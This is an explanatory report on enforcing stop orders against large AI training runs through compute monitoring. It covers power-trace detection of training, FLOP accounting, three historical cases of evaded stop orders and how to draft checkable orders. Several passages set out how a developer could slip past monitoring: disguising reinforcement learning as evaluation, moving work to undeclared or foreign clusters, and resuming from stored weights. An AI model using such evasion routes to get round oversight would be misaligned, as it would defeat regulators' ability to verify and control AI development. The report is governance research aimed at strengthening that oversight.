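# Enforcing stop orders on compute-intensive research through independent monitoring of computing use

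## What a stop order is and how computing use can reveal a breach

A stop order is a binding instruction to suspend or end a specified piece of research. Regulators, funders, courts and the leaders of research organisations can issue one, and a treaty could give an international body the same power. Medicine and government contracting have used stop orders for decades, but the idea is newer in AI. Compliance is hard to check there because the work happens on computers inside buildings that a company owns or rents, and an outsider cannot tell from outside the building whether it has ended. An outsider may be able to observe the computing, however. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which uses a great deal of electricity and leaves records on the machines.

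Stop orders can also cover other research that needs large computers, such as physical simulation or computational biology, but most of the literature on checking compliance concerns AI.

### Who can order research to stop

Drug regulation has a detailed procedure for stop orders. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can respond with a clinical hold. Under the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* (IND stands for "investigational new drug"), a hold either delays a proposed study or suspends a running one. If the study is running, the company may not recruit new subjects, and patients must stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The agency has 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. The company must then address every deficiency in the letter, the FDA reviews the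 response within 30 days, and the study may not start or resume until the agency gives notice. The eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations, lists failure to suspend a study on hold among the grounds for terminating the whole application.

A funder's power to stop work usually comes from a contract. Under FAR's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989), a standard clause in the US government's purchasing rules, the official in charge of a contract can at any time order the contractor to stop all or part of the work for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The contractor must comply immediately. The clause can apply to scientific research. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section F.3* includes the same text in the contract for a large US research centre. Courts can issue a comparable order, called an injunction, which one party to a dispute can seek against another.

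The closest model for a treaty body is the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the agency checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council. A similar AI agency would detect the breach, and governments would have to stop it. The rules that Baker and colleagues consider checkable include a "halt", which bars a developer from developing a model further or deploying it at scale as long as the model's security risks cannot be managed.

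An organisation's leaders can also order their own staff to stop. The order may bind staff as firmly as a regulator's would, but for the organisation as a whole it is a voluntary pause, meaning one it imposes on itself and can lift by itself. The AI training pauses of 2026 were of this kind.

Two other measures resemble a stop order. A delayed start applies to work that has not begun, as when the FDA puts a hold on a proposed study. Because there is no running job to wind down, any sign of the job is a breach. A ban on release lets the research continue but restricts who may use the result. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every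 customer to comply. As Anthropic described it, the directive did not require the company to stop training a successor. A ban on release is much easier to check than a stop order, since anyone can try to use the product. But as Baker and colleagues note, checking public products misses what a developer does out of public view, which includes most research.

### The machines, the work and the traces

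An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers mount several in a server, then connect hundreds or thousands of servers with fast cables to form a cluster, which can work on one problem as if it were a single machine.

A program called the job scheduler divides the cluster's chips among jobs. When a researcher submits a job requesting a number of chips, the scheduler queues it, starts it when chips are free, and typically logs who submitted it, how many chips it got and when it began and ended. These logs are the clearest record of what a cluster did, but their weakness is that the organisation under the order keeps them. Telemetry provides another record through automatic measurements of power draw, network traffic and how busy each chip is.

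The traces vary with the workload, which is the job or group of jobs that the cluster is running for one purpose. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from a large body of data. It uses many chips working in lockstep. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle that repeats about once a second, in which all the chips calculate at high power and then exchange their results at lower power. The whole building's electricity use pulses at that rhythm. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, produces slower pulses with deeper dips.

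Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, for instance to answer customers. Requests arrive and finish at irregular moments, so the mix of work changes at every step and the power draw fluctuates irregularly. Reinforcement learning (RL) combines inference with training. The model attempts tasks, which is inference, then a program scores the attempts and a training step adjusts the model according to the scores. For much of its duration, an RL run would probably look like inference for customers, which matters a good deal if the order forbids RL. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says that the stages after pretraining typically need far less computing, but it was written before developers began to run RL at large scale.

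Some evidence suggests that outsiders can detect these differences. On simulated data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues' detector caught at least 96% of training runs whose operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), measured real GPU current for 23.4 hours. A statistical model fitted only to data from idle chips and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training. The first method would use a meter for a whole facility, but no one has yet tested it on a real one. The second was tested on real hardware, but it used sensors close to the chips, which an inspector may not be able to install.

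Both methods recognise a pattern of electricity use but do not identify the project behind it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power data alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. An outside observer also cannot tell what an AI model is being trained for. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Enforcing an order against one named project therefore also requires evidence from inside the organisation.

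### Counting the computing

The size of a computing job is the number of arithmetic operations in it. One floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places, is one FLOP. (FLOP per second is a speed. The two differ as distance differs from velocity, and careless writing often mixes them up.) For a job that runs at a steady rate:

**total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second achieved by each chip × seconds**

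Suppose 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 30 days. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For comparison, a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This cluster would need about 290 days to perform that many operations.

The formula uses achieved speed, which is lower than nominal speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has a nominal speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and the example assumes that the chips achieve about 40% of that. An inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long, but not how efficiently, can still calculate an upper limit on the total computation by using the nominal speed. In the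 example, that limit is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Because the efficiency is often uncertain, counting chip time can be more practical. A GPU-hour is one accelerator reserved or running for one hour, and the example uses 7.2 million GPU-hours. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

A power meter provides good evidence that a large machine is running, but poor evidence of how much it has calculated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the continuous draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts (MW), so the run in the example would use about 7.2 gigawatt-hours. But converting energy use back into a number of operations is imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest hidden computation that a power trace cannot exclude when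 the operator is trying to deceive the auditor. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case figure was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the trace alone could not rule out a hidden job as big as the machine itself. With much stronger conditions, including a right to re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059.

### Why large runs are easier to observe than small experiments

The general argument for monitoring computing is that AI research has few other inputs that anyone can monitor. Sastry and colleagues compare it with data and algorithms, which people can copy very easily and which are very hard to control once published. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and their owners can deny people the use of them. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another, so inspectors can account for its time by ruling out forbidden work in every hour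 it demonstrably spent on permitted work.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes much the same case. Computing is necessary for the most capable models, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because it takes place in large data centres. Its supply is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so counting chips can begin near the factory.

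The weakest assumption is that forbidden research needs a large amount of computing. Shavit acknowledges that his monitoring scheme depends on the most advanced models continuing to require large-scale training, and that researchers disagree about whether they will. If better algorithms let a forbidden project succeed with a hundredth of the computing, monitoring would be much less likely to reveal it.

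In the worked example, 100 of the 10,000 chips running for the same 30 days would perform about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP and draw a proportional share of the power, about 0.1 MW. An investigator looking for the full cluster would have a manageable number of sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Above 0.1 MW, the range is 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and hospitals, hotels and refrigerated warehouses have similar loads. Yet a job of 10²³ operations may still be harmful. The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at that level for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than for other models.

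Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips over several months. Below that scale, inspectors would need more precise methods and would have to intrude on ordinary computers. Most verification relies on samples and approximations, so small violations can be lost in statistical noise. Shavit also rejects using hardware to enforce rules on small-scale AI on ethical grounds, because it would mean policing people's personal computers.

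### What an enforcer must establish

Total computing use is not a reliable test of whether research has stopped after a stop order, because use can fall while the research continues or stay high after it ends.

An organisation can obey a stop order in full without its computing use falling. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that chips freed by slower research can serve customers instead. It quotes a registration statement (the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public) in which Anthropic reports that demand for computing has historically exceeded its capacity. Such a company has good reason to put idle chips to work the same day. Computing use can also fall because a training run finished on schedule or customers went elsewhere, while the forbidden project continues on a small share of the organisation's chips or on someone else's.

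An enforcer therefore has to establish that the named work stopped, that it did not move elsewhere, and that it resumed only with permission.

Showing that the work stopped requires compute accounting, which matches the capacity of all known chips against a record of what each was used for. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the leading AI companies do not yet keep the records that an audit would need.

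An organisation can move the work to undeclared compute (chips or computing use it has not reported) or to a data centre in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names rented foreign capacity as a way around some forms of hardware monitoring. Even perfect records from the original site would not show that the work had continued elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the overall chance of catching a breach is roughly the chance of detecting it on that route. An enforcer with a limited budget therefore gains little from adding more checks on the main cluster if nobody is looking for other clusters.

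The rules for resuming work depend on the form of the order. A clinical hold has no end date, and a study that restarts without notice from the FDA is in breach, whatever the reason. A stop-work order under a US government contract runs for 90 days unless the parties agree to extend it, so the same activity can be a violation one week and lawful the next. In both cases, the enforcer has to keep monitoring for as long as the order lasts and establish whether and when work resumed. Under a voluntary pause, the organisation decides for itself when to resume, so an outsider can check only whether it kept to any conditions it announced.

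## How stopped work has continued: three documented cases

Stop orders outside computing have failed in several ways. In Kenya, a company continued scanning people's eyes for two months after the data protection regulator told it to stop. In the United States, a research funder learned nearly two years late about a virus experiment that it believed should have been reported immediately. Iran agreed to suspend its uranium enrichment programme, but some workshops kept making parts for it. Courts, auditors and inspectors left records of these cases that are detailed enough to establish who could have acted, and when.

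These three cases can show how enforcement fails, but they are too few to show how often, and the sample is skewed because all three were discovered. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme for about two decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and Russia's president did not confirm it until 1992.

### Iris scans in Kenya, 2022–2023

Worldcoin is a digital identity project that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded. Its operators scan people's irises with a device called the Orb and give them cryptocurrency in return. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, has an American and a German arm. The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) traces the dispute to more than a year before the summer of 2023, when most accounts begin.

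Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner discovered in March 2022 that the American company was collecting sensitive data from Kenyan residents and sending it abroad. On 23 June the office directed the company to restrict its processing of such data until 60 days had passed or the company had given a clear lawful basis for it. The company replied in July that it had stopped all Orb sign-ups, but it refused to block its mobile app or its operators' portal because it considered a 60-day delay disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers emailed the office to say that their clients would go ahead with processing, which Judge Roselyne Aburili later called "utter defiance".

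That description seems a little too strong. If the judgment reports the directive correctly, the 60 days ran out on 22 August, about three weeks before the email, so the company could have argued that the restriction had expired. The judge did not discuss this. The office also issued a registration certificate to the German arm dated the day after the email, and another to the American arm in April 2023. Registration is only one of several conditions that Kenyan law sets for handling personal data, but the company could easily have taken a new certificate from its regulator as encouragement.

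The office's next order, on 30 May 2023, was much plainer. It directed both companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately and to restrict processing of the data they already had. It gave them 14 days to prove that people had validly consented and to supply a sample of their contracts with local agents. The American company answered on 16 June, three days late. It argued that facial images were not sensitive data, that its contracts with users gave it a lawful basis, and that the Orb operators were not data processors because they had no access to the data. The office's summary of that letter does not mention any promise to stop.

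Worldcoin kept collecting data after the data protection office's letter of 30 May ordered it to cease. The letter had reserved the office's right to tell the public about its directives, but on 28 July the office issued a cautionary note instead. According to the civil society groups that later sued, the note urged Kenyans to be vigilant and to get proper information before disclosing sensitive data. The government suspended Worldcoin's operations on 2 August, 64 days after the order to cease. JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported that later that month a court in Nairobi granted an interim order against processing any new biometric data, in response to a complaint from the data protection office.

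The company was recruiting members of the public and the regulator knew about it, so nobody had to uncover this breach. The People Daily commentary *Worldcoin* puts the number of Kenyans who signed up at more than 300,000, although the judgment does not confirm that figure. But another regulator, the Communications Authority, told the court that it had been unaware of Worldcoin's activities. It had never received an application to approve the Orb, and it considered approval legally necessary before anyone used the device in Kenya.

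Tools for Humanity disputed most of this. Its chief legal officer swore that the company had submitted a data protection assessment in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023, that people took part voluntarily and with full information, and that the Orb needed no approval. He also called the lawsuit premature, because the company was still reviewing the regulator's enforcement notice. Platinum De Plus, the local contractor, said it had only done marketing, but a multi-agency investigation had concluded that it had operated Orbs. The investigation also found that some Worldcoin staff had installed the app on people's phones and accepted the terms for them.

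On 5 May 2025 the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had illegally continued to operate despite repeated directions to halt. The finding rests largely on the regulator's own account, although the judge noted that the companies had not answered important parts of the evidence. She prohibited them from collecting more biometric data without an adequate assessment or with consent obtained in exchange for tokens, and gave them seven days to destroy the data they held under the commissioner's supervision. According to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling*, the commissioner's office has since said that the company erased all the scans from 2023. The court gave its final ruling 23 months after the order to cease, but the Katiba Institute, one of the groups that sued, sees the outcome as proof that no technology operates above the law.

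The data was useful in the meantime because the consent form let the company send iris images to Germany and several other countries and train AI models on them. The May 2023 order restricted both collection and processing, but nothing in the judgment suggests that the Kenyan office could check what was happening on servers abroad.

### The EcoHealth grant, 2016–2021

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. From 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded its research on bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The Intercept (2023) reported that this partnership put EcoHealth at the centre of the debate over the origin of Covid-19. The enforcement question is separate from that debate, and NIH told auditors that it did not believe either of the disputed experiments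 was associated with the virus that caused the pandemic.

The most detailed account is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make certain respiratory viruses more dangerous or more contagious. In May 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether its work fell under the pause. EcoHealth answered that this was very unlikely. It offered to immediately stop all experiments with any modified virus that grew faster than a set benchmark, inform NIH and help decide what to do next. In July NIH agreed that the pause did not apply and adopted this stop-and-report condition, which EcoHealth had largely written.

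NIH changed the condition in 2018, after the government had lifted the pause. The terms for the grant's fifth year, which ran from June 2018 to May 2019, required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth exceeded that of the natural strain by more than one log (a factor of ten). Further research might then need a departmental review. As the auditors describe the new wording, it no longer required EcoHealth to stop, so whether the work stopped would depend on how NIH responded to the report. When NIH gave EcoHealth a new grant in June 2020, it restored the requirement to stop work immediately.

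EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth opened a draft in NIH's online system that July but submitted the report on 3 August 2021, 22 months late. Departmental policy required NIH to follow up on a missing report within 30 days of its due date, but the auditors found no evidence that NIH asked for this one before its letter of 23 July 2021. When NIH's staff read the report, they concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the tenfold threshold and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately.

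EcoHealth said that its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019, but the system locked them out because NIH had just renewed the grant, and that NIH did not return their calls. The auditors found that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report that month, but saw no evidence of a complete upload or of any message about technical trouble. EcoHealth also said that NIH had misread the result, and that it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, which it filed on time in 2018. NIH could not determine whether the two reports concerned the same experiment. The auditors did not assess the science, so it remains unresolved whether the virus exceeded the limit.

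If the experiment did belong to the fourth year, it took place before NIH softened the condition, so the 2016 requirement to stop immediately would presumably have applied. The audit does not discuss this problem with the fourth-year defence.

EcoHealth's best argument was that NIH had never set a time frame for "immediately", so an annual progress report was notice enough. The auditors agreed with NIH that a line in a progress report is not immediate notification, but they found no evidence that NIH had ever clearly defined how or how quickly EcoHealth should report. They recommended that NIH do so.

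The auditors did not establish whether experiments with that virus continued after the result, and the evidence is probably out of reach. In November 2021 NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files from Wuhan. EcoHealth's contract gave it the right to examine them, but the Wuhan institute did not respond to its request. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop paying the institute 18 months before NIH asked for the records. The auditors replied that federal rules required EcoHealth to ensure access anyway. Both were right, but NIH made a mistake by cutting off the money, its main leverage, before anyone had secured the evidence. EcoHealth staff had met Wuhan staff in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, so lack of contact was not the problem.

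The HHS Office of Inspector General criticised both organisations, but the larger failure seems to have been NIH's. NIH had identified the risk, set a condition, and had procedures for when to follow up, yet it did not notice for almost two years that the report was missing. This was partly because NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute and relied on EcoHealth to supervise it. NIH also mishandled its attempt to end the work. In April 2020 it terminated the grant "for convenience", which is not a valid ground under the regulations, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. In July it had to reinstate the grant, but suspended it in the same letter.

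### Iran's enrichment suspension, 2003–2005

Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran enriched uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed and can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. In September and November 2003, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called on Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activities. Iran responded with two decisions to suspend, on 29 December 2003 and 24 February 2004, which both sides described as voluntary. The suspension was therefore closer to a voluntary pause with outside inspectors than to a binding stop order.

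The first problem was which activities the suspension covered. A centrifuge programme involves making or importing parts, assembling, testing and installing the machines, and preparing the gas. A government that suspends only the running of its centrifuges can end the suspension with many more of them than it had before. Iran did not extend its halt to the manufacture of parts until the February decision. In its report of 1 June, the IAEA (2004) recalled that its board had called the two decisions useful steps, asked Iran to apply them to all such activities throughout the country, and told the agency's director general to verify that it did.

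A halt in part-making was hard to verify because the work took place in scattered workshops, some of them on military sites, where the IAEA (2004) reported taking environmental samples in January. To tell whether a workshop has stopped, inspectors need a baseline count of the parts and equipment present at the start. According to the IAEA's September report (2004), inspectors visited workshops to establish one between 29 May and 3 June, more than three months after Iran's decision, so until then they had little to compare a later count with.

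Some workshops never stopped. Dawn's *Iran to resume making centrifuge parts* reports testimony from John Bolton, then the US official responsible for arms control, that the IAEA board had just declared itself troubled by continued production. Bolton was a determined opponent of the Iranian government and added that the United States had never believed in the halt, but on continued production he was citing the board's formal position. He also disclosed that Iran had written to Britain, Germany and France to say that it was resuming production, which officially ended the halt about four months after it began.

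The inspectors also had reason to doubt what Iran told them. Iran's letter of October 2003 was supposed to give the full scope of its nuclear activities, but it left out drawings for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, and the related research and mechanical testing. The board deplored the omission.

The next attempt was better. By November 2004 the board's wording, as quoted by the IAEA (2004), explicitly covered the manufacture and import of centrifuge components. Iran reached a new agreement with the three European governments, and inspectors went to at least a dozen facilities to make inventories, seal equipment and install cameras. Within days the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board that the inspectors had verified the suspension. There was still a minor dispute over what the suspension covered, because Iran asked to keep using about 20 centrifuge components for research.

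In August 2005 Iran restarted uranium conversion, the chemical process that produces the gas for centrifuges, at its plant near Isfahan. The suspension agreement had covered conversion, and inspectors on site saw the restart at once. Detection was about as good as it can be, but it did not keep the plant closed, because the agency could only report what it saw and Iran had always maintained that it was free to end the suspension.

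The seals and cameras also gave no information about places the inspectors did not know of. An exile group, not the inspectors, had exposed parts of the programme in 2002. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported on 3 September that questions remained about how extensively Iran had tried to obtain enrichment equipment and how far it had progressed.

The inspectors did their part reasonably well. The weakness lay with the governments on the board and in the European negotiations. In 2004 they accepted a suspension before settling what it covered, and in 2005 they had no agreed response ready that could make Iran keep the plant shut.

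### What failed, and how much of it applies to computing

Detection was the main obstacle in only one of these cases. The Kenyan regulator knew that collection was continuing, but ending it took 64 days and another arm of government. The IAEA knew that workshops were still producing parts, and it watched the conversion plant at Isfahan restart. NIH did not know, but it could have found out by sending a letter. Better measurements of power or chip use would help detect continued work, but they would not have given the Kenyan regulator a quicker route to a court or kept the Isfahan plant shut.

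Each order was vague enough to allow a narrower reading, and the party under it took that reading. Kenya's first directive had an ambiguous end date, NIH did not define "immediately", and the IAEA board did not at first list which activities counted as "enrichment-related". Orders to stop computing work have nearly the same problem, and it may be worse there. An order to stop "training" a model might or might not cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, small trial runs or the use of one model to produce training data for another. The equivalent of the centrifuge workshops is preparing data and testing code at small scale while the main cluster stands idle, so that the forbidden run starts further ahead when the order ends. The remedy is mostly more precise drafting, and the longer list in the IAEA board's later wording was a step in that direction.

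NIH and the IAEA both relied on the ordered party's own reports. NIH depended on EcoHealth to report when a virus had passed the growth threshold, and the IAEA began with a declaration from Iran that turned out to be incomplete. Computing gives an enforcer some advantages, because an electricity supplier, a chip vendor or a landlord may hold records that the developer did not write. There was no comparable independent record of viral growth in Wuhan. But to learn the purpose of the computing work, an inspector still depends heavily on the organisation's own logs and staff records.

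A conditional order would recreate the EcoHealth problem. If a regulator lets a company train a model on condition that it stops when the model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company chooses when to test for the ability, runs the test and interprets the result. It can then argue, as EcoHealth did, that the result did not cross the threshold, or that it had already mentioned the result elsewhere. A limit on the amount of computing is cruder, but outsiders have a better chance of checking it.

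In each case, an organisation that the enforcer did not deal with directly did some of the work. Platinum De Plus denied that it handled data. The Wuhan institute answered to EcoHealth, and eventually stopped doing so. Iran spread its part-making across workshops that inspectors had to visit one by one. An AI developer may likewise rent chips from a cloud company, buy training data from another firm and share a project with a foreign affiliate.

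A cloud company charges for the time its customers use, so it has its own records of that use and a commercial reason to keep them accurate. Neither the Wuhan institute nor the Kenyan contractor offered an enforcer anything similar. But an enforcer can use a cloud company's records only if the order, or a law behind it, gives it access. If the contractor is abroad, access may depend on a foreign government, as it did in Wuhan. The EcoHealth case also suggests copying the records before cancelling the contract, because the contractor has little reason to cooperate afterwards.

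In two of the three cases, nobody was charged with following up. NIH's policy gave its staff a deadline for chasing late reports, yet the missing report went unnoticed through almost two years of correspondence about the same grant. In Kenya, one office wrote letters while another did not know that the project existed. In Iran's case, by contrast, the board had told a named official to verify the suspension and report back, and the agency produced written reports every few months, which is why the dates of Iran's decisions, inspections and evasions are so well documented. The reporting did not guarantee compliance, but it meant that the governments on the board could not claim ignorance.

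Prompt follow-up matters more in computing because the work can finish sooner. A 30-day training run would have ended before the Kenyan government acted, and it could fit within the 30 days that NIH's staff had to follow up on a late report. An enforcer that checks compliance with a computing stop order once a month may therefore find the forbidden model already complete.

The IAEA's use of seals would transfer less well to data centres. The seals worked because the equipment under them had no permitted use during the suspension, so a broken seal was a breach. A data centre under a stop order will usually keep running other work, so inspectors could seal it only if the order covered everything in the building. Otherwise they have to distinguish prohibited computing from permitted computing while both are possible, which is much harder than checking a seal.

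The other difference is what remains after the work stops. Tools for Humanity still had its scans when the government suspended it, and the court had to order their destruction separately. A half-trained AI model is also a set of files, so its developer can store it, copy it to another site and continue training from the same point. A centrifuge plant can restart too, but moving it means moving thousands of machines. An order that stops a training run without covering the saved model therefore leaves most of the completed work intact, and the developer can resume wherever it can find enough chips.

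## Writing an order whose observance can be checked

A checkable stop order specifies which work is forbidden and which may continue, the sites and contractors it binds, and a deadline. It also specifies what the organisation must preserve, who must confirm compliance in writing, who may inspect, and how the work can resume. The order must explicitly cover the saved files of a half-trained model.

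None of the AI laws and proposals described below has all of these parts. One of the closest is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order large AI companies to restrict or shut down their systems after a serious incident. Its gaps are instructive because its drafters clearly thought about verification.

### What each part is for

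If the order defines the forbidden work loosely, the developer decides what it covers and could continue reinforcement learning by calling it evaluation.

The order also has to list the work that may continue. Without a workable exemption, an order can stop far more than it was meant to. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic cut off every customer to comply with a directive about foreign nationals. A loose exemption can let the targeted work continue, because "safety research" can include training a large model to study it. One remedy is to make the organisation declare each permitted job in advance, with the number of chips it may use. Any other job on the cluster then breaches the order, whatever its purpose.

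The order has to bind contractors, cloud suppliers and foreign affiliates too. H.R. 9917 is weak on this point because its emergency orders bind only the company and not its affiliates (companies under common control), even though it counts affiliates' revenue when testing whether the company is large enough to fall under the law. A better order would apply wherever the organisation runs work or pays someone else to run it. Suppliers need their own copy of the order, because they have no reason to refuse the work if they don't know about it.

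The deadline should be a date and an hour. H.R. 9917 requires a company to confirm that it has carried out the order "as soon as practicable", which could lead to the same dispute that NIH and EcoHealth had over "immediately". The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so each day spent arguing over what is practicable adds noticeably to the model's training.

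The preservation requirement covers the logs and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Without it, the organisation could delete the evidence of how far the work had got. But the organisation could also use the preserved weights to continue the work. The order should therefore require it to list every copy and give the monitor each file's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. If the organisation later gets permission to resume, the monitor can check that it starts from the same files. The hash does not show whether anyone trained a second copy in the meantime. H.R. 9917 requires companies to preserve weights and telemetry, but it does not define telemetry or mention scheduler logs, code or staff messages.

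A written confirmation commits a named officer to a claim that inspectors can test, such as the hour each job ended. The Kenyan regulator instead received a letter of legal argument that apparently contained no promise to stop. Under H.R. 9917, the company's confirmation also triggers DHS's duty to verify compliance. If the company never confirms, DHS has no such duty, although it could still investigate and subpoena documents.

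The order itself, or a law behind it, needs to grant inspection rights before anyone has to use them. NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute, and when it asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks, it did not get them.

Finally, the order should set out who decides that work may resume, and on what evidence. H.R. 9917 has no clause on this. A company under a DHS order could ask for reconsideration or go to court, but the bill, unlike an FDA hold letter, gives it no list of things to fix. That leaves the company to judge when it has done enough, or to contest an order with no clear end.

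### Four ways to define the forbidden work

A limit on computing is the easiest definition for an outsider to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a global halt, use one in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The 10,000-chip cluster would reach the lower limit in 42 minutes and the upper one in just under three days.

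The draft also prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At the same speed per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on cluster size therefore helps enforce the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP much more than it helps enforce the monitoring requirement at 10²².

A computing limit has to specify which training stages count toward it, or a developer can keep each stage below the limit while exceeding it in total. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run. H.R. 9917 instead covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the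 speed in the earlier example. If the price halves, a developer can use twice as much computing without being covered by the bill, unless DHS revises the rule.

That is the wrong direction, because better algorithms and data make a run of any given size more capable each year. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their upper limit will be more capable, perhaps much more so, by the time a treaty takes effect. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in a June 2026 policy framework, which would start with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and eventually replace it with tests of capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

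Naming a particular model or run works well when the danger is already known. Staff understand the order, and the run can usually be identified from scheduler logs. But a name is easy to change, so the order has to identify the run by its files and code, and cover any model that starts from those files or is trained on the original model's outputs. Even then, it does not cover a similar model that another team builds from scratch.

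A definition by purpose, such as "research that makes models more capable", fits the risk best but is the hardest to check, because capabilities research and safety research use the same chips and much of the same code. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's internal rules, objects that the company itself draws the line between the two. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into algorithms as well as computing, since a computing limit alone would not stop progress, but they have to rely on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification to enforce the research restrictions.

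The remaining option is to measure what the model can do. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text in tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)**

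Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and that OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token was 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76, and would be near 50% between 0.68 and 0.7. Small changes in the score may therefore matter a great deal, so a limit on it would need precise measurement.

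Pretraining works by lowering perplexity, so a developer can watch a run approach the limit and stop before crossing it. But Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. As The Vanguard USA notes, he acknowledges that developers use different data and that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, increases ability without lowering perplexity. A perplexity limit could therefore miss reinforcement learning that improves such reasoning.

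Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported that Sam Altman backed the idea. It remains a proposal, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date. He did propose that developers stay below the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a defined milestone.

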